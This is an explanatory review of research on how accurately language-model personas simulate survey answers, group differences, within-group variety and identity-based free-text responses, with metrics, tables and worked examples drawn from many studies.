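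An identity prompt can bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs from the average. Without an identity prompt, the models rated emails as less polite than people did, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against a human average of 0.58. Identity prompts tended to raise the ratings, which improved the match. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group differed from the average. Most of the improvement came from correcting the models' general tendency to rate emails too low.

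Larger models matched people better overall, but size made no difference to how much an identity prompt helped.

### How accurate the strongest models are

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, did test some of the strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. If θₖ is the true share of people who choose option k and cₖ is the model's estimate, a model is worth

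r = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ) / Σ (cₖ − θₖ)²

people, where the researchers average the top and bottom of the fraction over many questions. For a single question on which a group splits 50–30–20 and the model estimates 90–10–0, the result is 0.62 / 0.24, or about 2.6 people. An estimate that bad is hardly better than asking three members of the group.

On 961 questions from older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people and GPT-6 Astra as accurate as a sample of 21, while open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters matched samples of 6 to 8. On a question that splits the public 60–40, a random sample of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points. Accuracy varied widely across questions and surveys. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and on survey collections from Africa, Latin America and a wider set of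 countries, that model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 people.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that their estimates are right. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models gave an estimate only as informative as a survey of 25 people.

The researchers also asked models to estimate how 20 subgroups, such as women, younger voters and members of each party, answered weekly US polls. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were on average as accurate as polling 27 members of the subgroup. Using the whole population's real result for every subgroup was as accurate as polling 15, so naming the group added information. But for broad groups close to the national average, such as men and women, the population result was more accurate than the best model's estimate, equivalent to polling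 179 people rather than 34.

Once the prompt included the real population result, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for subgroups were as accurate as a survey of 163 people. The estimates evidently captured a good deal of how groups differ from the average, and much of the model's error was in the average itself. Much smaller models had a similar problem with the politeness ratings.

For these figures, the models estimated a group's answers rather than answering in character. The researchers also averaged the answers of 16 personas, but this was not consistently more accurate. They did not measure whether simulated members of a group vary as much as real ones. The studies that have measured this in detail used somewhat older or smaller models, so it is unclear how much Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra understates the variation within groups.

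### Missing answers and typical people

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, compared three models with 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each persona listed six facts, including age, education and party. Among the real participants, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. All 340 of GPT-5.4-mini's personas agreed, while 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's disagreed. Gemini 3 Flash got the average almost exactly right but put 63% of its personas in a single category.

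Answers varied less than people's for two of the models and more for the third. The variance of GPT-5.4-mini's answers was 0.26 times the human variance, Gemini's 0.91 times and Claude's 1.64 times. All three models chose the neutral option for only 0% to 5% of people. The researchers used a low temperature of 0.2 and took each persona's most common answer over ten runs, which could reduce the spread. But an ordinary statistical model that used the same six facts, and also gave one best guess per person, had 0.71 times the human variance.

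Improving one kind of accuracy can reduce another. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a more formal prompt brought Claude's answers closer to individual participants' answers but made the overall distribution less accurate.

When a survey question lets people choose several options, there may be some that no simulated respondent chooses. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave models including Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 500 personas with four demographic facts each. On the three questionnaires that allowed the fairest comparison, no simulated person chose the option in 66 of the 128 combinations of model and answer option. In two of five models, no simulated American reported having been to an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents did. In two of three models, no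 simulated German named immigration as an important issue, although 23% of real Germans did.

Predicting each persona's most likely answer would have this effect, since few combinations of age, gender, region and education make an emergency visit more likely than not.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) found the same tendency in a larger comparison, *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built personas from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, with details that included personal values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions as each persona. These details accounted for 19% of the variance in the real participants' answers, and the rest came from differences between people whose details were similar. In the simulated answers, the variance linked to these details was 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

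Asking the same persona repeatedly did not restore the missing individual variation. Its answers varied only 12% as much as the part of people's answers that the persona does not explain. A check of total variance could easily miss this. The reported figures imply that Gemini's answers had roughly 90% of the human variance, but that most of it came from differences between personas rather than among simulated people with the same profile. Because personas influence the answers too strongly, they can also exaggerate differences between groups.

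*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that the models' answers, though they follow the profile closely, are not especially good predictions of what each person would say. It compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On General Social Survey questions the models at best equalled the table, and on the World Values Survey, which covers values in dozens of countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Larger models did not solve the problem. However, the table uses real answers to the same question, which a researcher would not have for a question nobody has asked yet.

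Simulated people can be unrealistic even if the percentages on every question are correct. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Among people who are hard to match, at the 95th percentile of distance, the nearest simulated person was 20% to 37% farther away than the nearest other real person for six models.

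They also created random people by drawing each answer separately from the real percentages. This ignores every connection between a person's opinions, so a committed atheist may well attend church every week. These random people were still closer to the real ones than the models' people were, and their distances were 16% too large on one survey and 25% on the other. The models did worse partly because their percentages were wrong. Correcting these question by question put them slightly ahead of the random people. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer in some settings. No language model did as well as a simple statistical model that reproduced the links between pairs of questions, although that model had the advantage of being fitted to the same people.

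### Memorised surveys and new questions

Most of these tests use surveys whose results have been online for years, so a model may reproduce memorized answers instead of predicting the group's views. Bang and colleagues found a likely example in Claude Fable 5.2, which was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey but between 13 and 79 on the other six collections of survey questions. Those six include another set of US polls, so familiarity with American opinion cannot fully explain the difference.

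GPT-3 may also have memorized some election results. Its training text ended in 2019, after the results of 2012 and 2016 were known. Its estimate of the Republican vote was off by 1.3 points in 2012, 4.5 in 2016 and 6 in 2020. Memorization would explain why the error was largest in 2020, but three elections are too few to confirm it.

Even partial memory of a published table can matter. For example, a model could recall that about a fifth of Americans hold some view and adjust the figure for a persona's age or party. Doudkin found that models declined to recite the published tables when asked, but that doesn't rule out partial memory.

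He also asked the models, without personas, to estimate the percentage of the population that would choose each option. The average error was 6.27 points, compared with 12.39 for the simulated people, and the direct estimates were more accurate in all nine comparisons. A good match with published totals is therefore weak evidence that a model has simulated people. For three narrow demographic groups whose results were unpublished, neither method was more accurate than repeating the national figures.

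*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gets round this problem by using unpublished data from a private 2010 experiment on how Korean consumers choose instant noodles. Models reproduced reasonably well how choices changed between conditions. But no model matched the distribution of the number of packets people bought better than a baseline that ignored the conditions and always gave the pooled human distribution. So models' poor match to the spread of human answers is not limited to surveys they may have seen.

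Another way to test for memorisation is to use new polls. Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after all their models had finished training. On these questions, the models were worth between 7 and 49 people and ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys. Overall, they did better than on the older questions, probably because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe. Memorisation is therefore not the main source of their accuracy.

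But a new poll often repeats an old question. In the weekly US polls, 44 questions appeared again within five weeks, and the earlier result estimated the later one as accurately as a poll of 286 people would. A model whose training data shows roughly how Americans have felt about a president for years can do well at predicting next month's approval rating. It may do much worse on a policy first proposed after its training ended, and tests on recurring questions cannot show whether it does.

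Closed questions also don't show how people talk. Santurkar and colleagues caution that opinions measured through multiple choice may not carry over to open conversation, where a model generates its own wording. For example, a model impersonating blind Americans could match their answers about border policy to the percentage point and still, when asked to explain those answers, mention that it can't see the border.

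## Survey comparisons between groups: differences shrunk or exaggerated

A model can look fairly accurate for each of two groups and still get the difference between them badly wrong. Suppose 60% of people in one country would answer yes to a survey question, and 40% in another. A model that is off by 10 percentage points in each country might give 70% and 50%, which keeps the gap at 20 points. It might also give 50% and 50%, which erases the gap, or 70% and 30%, which doubles it. The total variation distance is the same in all three cases because it compares each simulated country only with its real counterpart.

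### Measuring the difference itself

Chae and colleagues designed Cultural Divergence Preservation to detect such errors. It is based on the countries' average distance from their common centre, which they call the cultural divergence:

CD = (1 / |C||Q|) Σ JS(p_cq, p̄_q)

Here |C| and |Q| are the numbers of countries and questions, JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, p_cq is the distribution of answers to question q in country c, and p̄_q is the centre, an average that gives every country equal weight. The score is the simulated CD divided by the human CD. For the example above, different simulations would get these scores:

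| Simulated share answering yes | Error in each country | Simulated gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 10 points | 20 points | 104% |
| 50% and 50% | 10 points | none | 0% |
| 70% and 30% | 10 points | 40 points | 415% |
| 52% and 48% | 8 points | 4 points | 4% |
| 80% and 20% | 20 points | 60 points | about 1,000% |
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | 20 points, reversed | 100% |

The score is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. A gap of 4 points is a fifth of the real one, and a fifth squared is 4%. Tripling the gap should give 900%, but the exact figure is somewhat higher because the rule is most accurate for small gaps. A score of 50% therefore means the differences have kept about 70% of their size. The swapped countries in the last row show why Chae and colleagues advise against using the score as a general measure of quality.

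### Three ways to simulate a country

Chae and colleagues tested four openly available models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The models answered six questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as happiness and abortion, as people from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also took a 50-item personality test as people from Argentina, Australia and India. The study simulated 300 people per country for each model and type of persona.

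The human CD was 0.0219 for the values survey and 0.0047 for the personality test, on a scale that runs up to 1. Real countries evidently gave quite similar answers, so the loss of their differences is easy to overlook. Replacing every country's real distribution with the average of all countries produced an error only 9.3% as large as the models' typical error on the values survey, and 2.3% as large on the personality test.

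They compared three types of persona. The simplest gave only the country. For the second, they took a one-line character from a public collection, assigned it to a country and had a model expand it into a short profile. The third listed more than 20 attributes, including income, religion, political leaning, personality and hobbies. The table gives the scores across the eight combinations of model and survey, the gap sizes that the square rule implies, and how often each type came closest to people's answers, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

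| Persona | Score | Approximate gaps, relative to real ones | Closest to people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 1.4–2.2 times | 0 of 8 |
| Short character profile | 44–99% | 0.7–1 times | 2 of 8 |
| Detailed profile | 14–59% | 0.4–0.8 times | 6 of 8 |

In all eight combinations, the personas that usually matched each country best also shrank the differences between countries most. Conversely, the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, scored 99% for differences between countries on the values survey when given short character profiles, while the best model with detailed profiles scored 27%. Yet Gemma's answers were almost four times as far from people's answers as the best model's were.

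Much of the exaggeration probably arises because the model's answers vary too little within each country. The country-only prompt was the same for all 300 people from a country and described "an average human being" who was born and lives there. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another are very happy. A model that always gives each country's typical answer would produce 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

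The detailed profiles had a different problem, because the researchers drew the attributes from the same list for every country. Simulated Kenyans, for example, were no more likely to be religious than simulated Germans. The researchers caution that this may account for part of the flattening. It probably accounts for most of the flattening on the personality test, because the profiles stated the traits the test measures, and those traits had the same distribution in every country. The results don't show that detail by itself erases national differences. A fairer test would use profiles drawn from each country's own census and survey data.

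The experiment also used only English prompts, tested none of the strongest models available, and covered only three countries in the personality test. Differences between national surveys can also come from translation or from the kinds of people who took part, so a model that matched the human CD exactly would not necessarily be reproducing cultural differences.

### Exaggerated partisans

In comparisons within the United States, models often exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the variation within them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compares three models with people on three surveys, using personas that state age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, while the spread of answers within each party was 0.41 to 0.91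 times the human spread.

As a result, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real ones. This ratio is larger than the ratio of the gaps because explained variance grows with the square of the gap, and grows further when members of the same party disagree less. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the three models, was the most extreme on every measure. However, the researchers tested it on only one survey and had it answer all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistently partisan.

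Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case in the General Social Survey. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. With two equally large political groups, that would be a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations among people and 1.6 among simulated people. The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

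Errors in the simulated gaps between groups can lead to bad decisions even when overall percentages are reasonable. Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a team used simulated answers to decide which group to target with a product or message. The simulated gaps were two to four times too large, and the team would choose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the World Values Survey, up to 41% of the simulated splits between groups did not exist among real people.

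Models predict the direction of a difference between groups better than its size. A model can be right that Republicans favour something more than Democrats do and still be far wrong about how much more. Imam tested a system for simulating European populations on 400 cases from opinion surveys, and it got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% to 82.9% for other methods and about 50% for guessing. The earlier regressions on ChatGPT's simulated election-survey answers had a similar error rate, with about 15% pointing the wrong way. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents' answers predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four ways of dividing people.

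### How much a persona can explain

If a label such as "Republican" has too strong an effect, telling the model more about the person might weaken it, but only if the extra facts are related to the answer. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this relation in ten sets of people's ratings, such as how toxic a tweet was or whether a comment was ironic. The raters' recorded characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variance in their ratings, and 1.4% for the politeness of emails. Most of the explainable variance came from differences between the texts. By contrast, personal characteristics and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

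Hu and Collier then gave models the personas of 600 participants in the 2012 election survey and had them predict answers to 21 questions. They used two sets of personal facts for each question, for a total of 42 tests. For comparison, they fitted a linear regression to the real answers using the same facts. The models' predictions explained more of the variance in the answers when the regression also explained more. One of the best models, with 70 billion parameters, explained about 81% as much as the regression. When the regression explained less than 10%, however, the models' predictions often explained almost nothing.

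This is consistent with the finding that models rely too heavily on politics. When party has little to do with confidence in banks, a model that divides respondents sharply by party produces a strong pattern that predicts almost nothing about people's actual answers.

Adding personas to the rating tasks brought only modest gains overall. For GPT-4, the best model on those tasks, personas improved irony detection but not the other three tasks. They helped most when raters disagreed often but only slightly, so that the right correction was to move a rating by one point.

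### More detail, less variety

Yao tested whether longer personas make simulated opinions more varied. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions, first without a persona and then as the same 20 invented people, each described at four levels of detail. A separate model extracted the individual opinions from the answers, and Yao measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

Naming an occupation in a single sentence produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and made the opinions less varied on three of the seven models. Adding education, income, religion and politics then changed the average distance by only 0.004. A full biography restored a little variety. Human judges who compared answers from the two shortest types of persona chose the job-only answer as broader 38% of the time and the one with demographic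 facts 29% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Adding more personas increased the variety of opinions more than lengthening their descriptions did. When Yao split the 20 personas into four random groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. These results don't show which personas are most realistic, because the experiment had no human answers to compare with. A simulation could score well by producing many opinions that almost nobody holds.

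In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) picked pairs of real groups that disagreed strongly about political questions, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, and checked whether a model's answers for the same groups differed too. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement was weak or negative, reaching 0.30 at best. Choosing only pairs that disagreed strongly may have lowered these correlations, since it left less variation for the models to reproduce.

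The models' internal representations of different personas became more alike as the researchers added education, decision-making style and background to age and gender. The average distance between them fell by up to 59%, and by less in base models than in aligned ones. Stretching a persona to more than 2,000 tokens without adding new attributes had no consistent effect, so longer wording was not the main cause.

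The shorter personas also led to better predictions. When models predicted whether marketing emails would get many clicks, they were right 70% of the time using personas with only age and gender, compared with 59% using detailed customer profiles. But GPT-5.2 had written those profiles from what it could find about the brands' typical customers, so the result shows that invented detail can make predictions less accurate but is only weak evidence about detail collected from real people.

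### Noise that looks like individuality

A longer persona can also seem to improve a simulation by making its answers less consistent. In the experiments on Democrats and Republicans, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among real people. Adding life stories, raising the temperature or telling the model to avoid stereotypes weakened these correlations, but mainly because the same persona gave different answers when asked the same question again.

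People mostly give the same answers when they take a survey twice. With these remedies, one model's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as participants who retook a survey after ten days. When the researchers made the personas as consistent as people, the remedies no longer improved the correlations.

They proposed giving each persona lasting quirks instead. A simulated Democrat might rarely follow politics, value tradition and be somewhat more conservative on taxes than most people with similar politics. The researchers draw these traits at random, then adjust the answers so that each party's totals match those of a separate half of the survey's real participants. On one survey, the error in the correlations fell to 1.68 at 95% of human consistency. Other personas made equally consistent had errors of 2.24 to 2.54, and two samples of real people differ by 1.10. The quirks make the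 simulated public more realistic as a whole, but they are random and carry no information about any particular person. The gap between the parties is correct because the researchers took it from real survey results.

### When the starting opinion matters more

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether personas change their minds as people do. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and then gave their opinion again on a five-point scale. Six models did the same task, using a persona for each participant that included their demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and actual starting opinion.

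Five of the six models had no significant bias in either direction, but their predictions were off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. The sixth model's were off by 0.90. The models' stated opinions changed more often than people's did, but in smaller steps, and most models chose the neutral option too often. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to people's rankings.

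The researchers then removed the demographics, the personality traits or both from the personas for three of the models, with inconsistent effects. When both were removed, the average difference between human and simulated opinions went from 0.011 points to −0.005 for GPT-5 Mini and from 0.055 to 0.073 for Qwen3-32B.

This is weaker evidence against demographic detail than it may seem. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average difference, so it cannot show whether the models became worse at predicting individuals. The personas also still contained the starting opinion, and demographics and personality had little effect on how real participants changed their minds, so the extra facts had little left to explain.

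In a second experiment, the models had to guess the starting opinions from the other facts. All six got the distribution wrong, producing too few strong opinions, and their predictions after reading the comments were then significantly biased as well. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulated debate could drift further from human behaviour with each round, because every round starts from opinions the model produced in the previous one.

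### Personas from interviews

Park and colleagues tested simulations that used details from interviews with the people being simulated. After their interviews, the 1,052 participants completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and other tasks. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the model chose the same answer as the participant on 150 core questions of the General Social Survey.

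| Basis of the prediction | Same answer as the participant |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were barely more useful than giving everybody the most common answer, and a paragraph written by the participants themselves was no better. The interview added nine percentage points. Accounts of this study often quote a higher figure of 85% for the interviews, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a share of participants' own consistency, not a rate of matching answers. On that scale, the demographic personas originally scored about 70%, so the interview added 15 points. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026)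 cites a later version with 83% and 74%. Dividing the current matching rates by the participants' consistency rate of 79.5% gives about 87% and 76%, a difference of 11 points.

Personas that included interviews and survey answers also exaggerated political differences less. The average correlation between ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 with demographic personas and 0.38 with the combined personas, which closed 60% of the gap. The spread of answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 times the human spread. With demographic facts alone, the model's answers matched the person's own 61% of the time and matched the answers it gave when given no information about the person 75% of the time. With the combined personas, these figures were 73% and 64%.

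The amount of detail mattered less than its subject. Removing 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary reached 68.7%, so the participants' way of speaking contributed little. The transcripts directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. In games where participants divided real money, the interviews did not help, and no persona predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. Several members of the team have a stake in companies that sell simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding them.

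Related projects have had mixed results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes simulated people, each based on more than 500 survey answers, that predicted 71.7% of new answers correctly. That is about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when retested, but the simulations reproduced only around half of the behavioural effects tested. According to *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), Peng and colleagues found that simulations based on full personas were no more accurate than those based on demographics alone. The same paper also cites an experiment in which interviews with tailored follow-up questions worked no better than fixed questionnaires.

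Differences in what the studies asked about may explain part of the disagreement, since Park and colleagues found large gains for social attitudes and none for economic games. Their method also requires interviewing a real person for each simulated one, so it can predict what existing participants would say about something new but cannot simulate members of a group that nobody has interviewed.

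## Free-text answers compared with those of real group members

Unlike a group label, an interview gives a model a person's own reasons for their views. Multiple-choice answers don't include reasons, so researchers who want to compare people's reasons with a model's need free-text answers from both.

### Members, imitators and models

Wang and colleagues did this with 3,200 participants in the United States. They covered 16 identities: Black, white and Asian people; men, women and non-binary people; Black men, Black women, white men and white women; Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z; and people with attention deficit disorder, with impaired vision or with no disability. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as if they were members. Outsiders could share part of the identity. Of the 100 people who imitated white men, for example,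 47 were white and 41 were men.

The experiment used nine open questions for each identity at most:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 1 | What is it like to be a Black woman in American society today? |
| Political opinion | 2 | What do you think about immigration? |
| Annotation | 3 | Is this message offensive, and why? |
| Range of ideas | 3 | What harm might an app for renting other people's personalities do? |

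The researchers picked the political topics on which the groups had differed most in a large 2022 survey. They used the annotation tasks only for race and gender, and asked only the models the last three questions.

In July and August 2023, the researchers collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Models refused to play the part less than 5% of the time. When one did, the researchers asked again, so the results leave out refusals.

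They then used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations. Two measures counted shared words and word pairs, and two used embeddings. The last two used a 1-to-5 rating of each answer, for example of how hard it made life in America sound. With four models, this made 24 comparisons per question.

### Closer to the imitators than to the members

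The table shows how many comparisons found a model's answers significantly closer to the imitations, which is the sign of misportrayal.

| Identity | Experience question (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority | 27 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 |

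When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me", though the question itself had nothing to do with eyesight.

Models can misportray a majority group too. Their accounts of being white resembled what outsiders wrote when imitating white people, and nearly all of these outsiders were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

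The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal. Answers from both people and models varied little with identity, so the models had few group differences to get wrong.

The counts show how consistent the pattern is, but not how large it is. All six measures describe the same texts, so 18 comparisons out of 24 are much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be. For many identities, the members' answers did not differ significantly from the imitations, so it matters little which of the two a model's answers resemble more. Members and imitators differed most clearly for groups such as Black people and Black women, which are not among the groups the models misportrayed most consistently.

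Some participants may also have used chatbots to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and counted those that looked machine-written:

| Identity | Members' answers | Imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |

The researchers found no reliable way to filter out such answers, so they left them in. Two of the six measures use only the human text nearest to each model answer, and a few machine-written imitations could be the nearest text for many model answers, which would make a model look closer to the imitators than it is. The counts are consistent with this, since women and non-binary people are among the misportrayed groups, while men and Millennials are not. But one reader's guesses are a weak basis for rejecting the result, and nobody did the same count for white people or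 people with impaired vision.

Using names instead of group labels usually improved the answers for Black men and women, but not Llama-2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for white people. The prompts with names also told the model to "speak exactly like" the person instead of from the person's perspective. In a separate check, a similar change of wording noticeably altered GPT-3.5's answers but barely affected GPT-4's, so the improvement in GPT-4's answers probably comes from the names.

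### Less variety than among people

All four models also gave less varied answers than real group members for nearly every identity, whether the researchers compared wording, embeddings or ratings. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. Real participants described more varied situations, including confusion over who counts as non-binary, and one used both "he" and "they".

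Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five rating categories. The rating method may have contributed to this. People rated their own answers, whereas GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers after seeing examples of only a 1, a 3 and a 5, so it may have seldom chosen a 2 or a 4. The rating method cannot explain all of the flattening, because the embedding measures show it too and do not depend on these ratings.

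Some of the uniformity has little to do with identity. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares human and model-written answers to an open survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model-written answer had 31 words and mentioned four themes, while the typical human answer had 12 words and mentioned one. Yet the model-written answers were more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. Human answers also asked for data to be deleted nearly three times as often as model-written ones. A single model-written answer can therefore look more thoughtful than a person's, even though a set of them repeats the same points.

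Wang and colleagues tried to restore the missing variety by raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.4. Its answers contained as many unusual words and word pairs as people's answers only at 1.4, when they turned into nonsense. Even then, they were less varied than people's answers on the other three measures.

Researchers sometimes use identity prompts just to collect a wider range of ideas, without claiming to represent anyone. The last three questions tested this use. Wang and colleagues compared demographic identities with political leanings, personality types, astrological signs and short descriptions of random people. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without demographic identities. The random descriptions usually worked best, although one measure favoured them because the models included the personal details in their answers.

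### Which groups become most uniform

A model that understates the variety within every group may do so more for some groups than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. The texts were about 30 words long and came in 13 formats, such as biographies, self-introductions and horror stories. For each group and format, the researchers compared the embeddings of every pair among 500 texts.

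Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, two texts about African Americans would be more alike than two about white Americans roughly 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations. This gender difference was consistent for African and Hispanic Americans, but for Asian and white Americans it depended on which embedding model the researchers used.

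GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority, which partly explains why its texts about minorities were more alike. But they were still more alike when Lee and colleagues looked separately at texts about hardship and texts about other things.

Most of these texts are about a member of a group, not in that person's voice. The researchers also had no human texts for comparison, and real accounts of some groups might be more alike than those of others. For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day is like and what values guide their decisions. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions as personas matched to these participants. The next table compares how varied the answers were when the prompt gave only the person's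 race.

| Group | Real people | Models | Models as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.917 | 1.684 | 88% |
| Black | 1.878 | 1.388 | 74% |
| Hispanic | 1.974 | 1.190 | 60% |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 | 60% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 | 58% |

The real groups were about equally varied, so differences between them cannot explain why the models' minority personas were so alike. The paper's formula, an average distance between embeddings, cannot produce scores this high for so many texts, so the scores are informative only in comparison with each other. The samples were also small, with only 21 to 28 real participants in each group.

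Some flattening is unavoidable in this test because every simulated member of a group got the same description. But this was also true of white personas, and they lost far less variety. Adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status to the descriptions raised the overall score from 1.621 to 1.713, closing about a third of the gap with real people, who scored 1.910.

### When identity crowds out the topic

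Varied answers can still say too much about the speaker's identity and too little about the question. Cheng and colleagues designed CoMPosT to detect this kind of caricature. Take a non-binary person who posts in an online forum about how to read guitar music. The method compares three sets of 100 texts, all from the same model:

- posts by a non-binary person about reading guitar music, which are the simulation under test
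- posts by "a person" about reading guitar music
- posts by a non-binary person with no topic given

The individuation test measures whether the simulation can be told apart from posts by an unspecified person. A classifier trained on embeddings of 80% of the texts sorts the remaining 20% into the two sets. If it does no better than chance (50%), the simulation is not a caricature and the test ends there.

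To measure exaggeration, the researchers compare the identity posts without a topic with the topic posts by "a person", and find the words that are significantly more common in each set. In this example, the identity words might include "gender" and "authentic", and the topic words "chords" and "notes". The researchers represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. They then subtract the average of the topic words from the average of the identity words, which gives a direction in the embedding space from topic to identity.

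They then calculate how closely each set of texts points in this direction, using the cosine of the angle. If s is the average for the simulation, s₀ the average for "a person" on the topic and s₁ the average for the identity without a topic, the exaggeration score is

E = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

A score of 0 means the simulation is as focused on the topic as an unspecified person's posts, and 1 means it reads as if the model had no topic. For example, if s₀ were −0.2, s₁ were 0.3 and s were 0.1, the score would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

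Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, with 14 identities based on race, gender, age and politics. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. In simulated interviews about contentious political questions, the top five were the same except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people. The classifier had trouble recognising men and women in the forum posts, but it had no trouble with the other identities there or with any identity in the interviews.

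Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships, which give the model little to write about except the identity, produced the most caricature. Narrower versions of the same topics produced less. Across five levels of detail on health, exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific.

In the guitar example, when GPT-4 answered as non-binary musicians, it wrote about expressing themselves beyond the limits of gender and about how accepting other guitarists were. Its answers as men described a guide to reading music as clear and helpful.

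CoMPosT needs no human answers, so researchers can use it on questions nobody has asked a real group, but it cannot measure how often real non-binary guitarists mention their gender. A low score does not guarantee realism, because the method detects a stereotype only if it displaces the topic. GPT-4's simulated women scored low even though some of their posts, written without a set topic, were enthusiastic about a new vacuum cleaner. The simulated men's posts praised a guide in the tone of a product review, and seem unlikely to be typical of what men say about learning an instrument.

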